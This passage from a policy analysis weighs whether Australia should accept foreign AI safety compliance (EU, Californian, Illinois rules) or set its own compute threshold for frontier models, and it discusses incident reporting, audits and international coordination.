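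| Accept foreign compliance | Lowest | High if the Act lists the accepted laws, low if developers must argue that a law is equivalent | Protection falls in Australia too, unless a regulator can withdraw acceptance |
| Set an Australian line | Highest | Low until the regulator explains how it will apply the line | No direct effect |

If Australia copied the EU's or California's compute threshold, developers that had already checked whether they crossed it would not need to check again. But if Australia fixed the EU's current figure in law and the European Commission later raised its own tenfold, developers of models between the two figures would have frontier duties in Australia that they no longer had in Europe. Those developers would have the strongest reason to stay out of the Australian market.

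Australia already accepts compliance with overseas rules in other fields. Its vehicle design rules accept many United Nations standards, and its medicines regulator uses assessments by comparable overseas bodies. California's SB 53 has a closer example. State officials can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict, but they must withdraw this permission if the rule no longer qualifies. A developer that chooses the federal rule and breaks it also breaks Californian law. Australia would likewise need to make breaking the foreign rule a breach of Australian law, because otherwise its regulator could do nothing when a foreign agency decided not to act.

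Full acceptance would also give up the main benefit of an Australian law, since the foreign laws do not require anyone to notify the Australian government. And if compliance with any foreign law were enough, a developer could choose California's, which has no compulsory audit or evaluation. It would make more sense to decide duty by duty. Australia could accept a safety framework written for Europe or an audit done for Illinois, while requiring its own incident notices and keeping the right to ask for further tests. The Joint Select Committee seems to favour something like this. Piper Alderman says the committee recommended aligning with international standards "where appropriate" and letting offshore laboratories meet some requirements through the network of safety institutes.

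Basing Australian law on American rules is risky because those rules could change quickly. An Australian law that accepted compliance with Joe Biden's 2023 order would have lost its basis when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Trump has since told federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. If Congress replaced the state laws with OpenAI's federal proposal, developers might face an evaluation they could wait out instead of Illinois's yearly audit.

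An Australian threshold would avoid that problem, but it would be worth the extra cost only if Australia had evidence that foreign thresholds missed a danger. A slightly different compute figure, chosen only for independence, would add legal work without improving safety. A power to designate additional models would give Australia much of the same freedom, and most developers would still face familiar rules.

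Australia would have more bargaining power if several countries adopted the same rules. In September Albanese signed a joint statement with Canada, Singapore, Norway, Finland and the European Commission calling for stronger safeguards (Information Age, *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*). The reported text does not commit them to common rules. If they agreed on one form for reporting incidents and accepted each other's evaluations, developers would duplicate less work, and a company avoiding the rules would have to give up a much larger market than Australia's.
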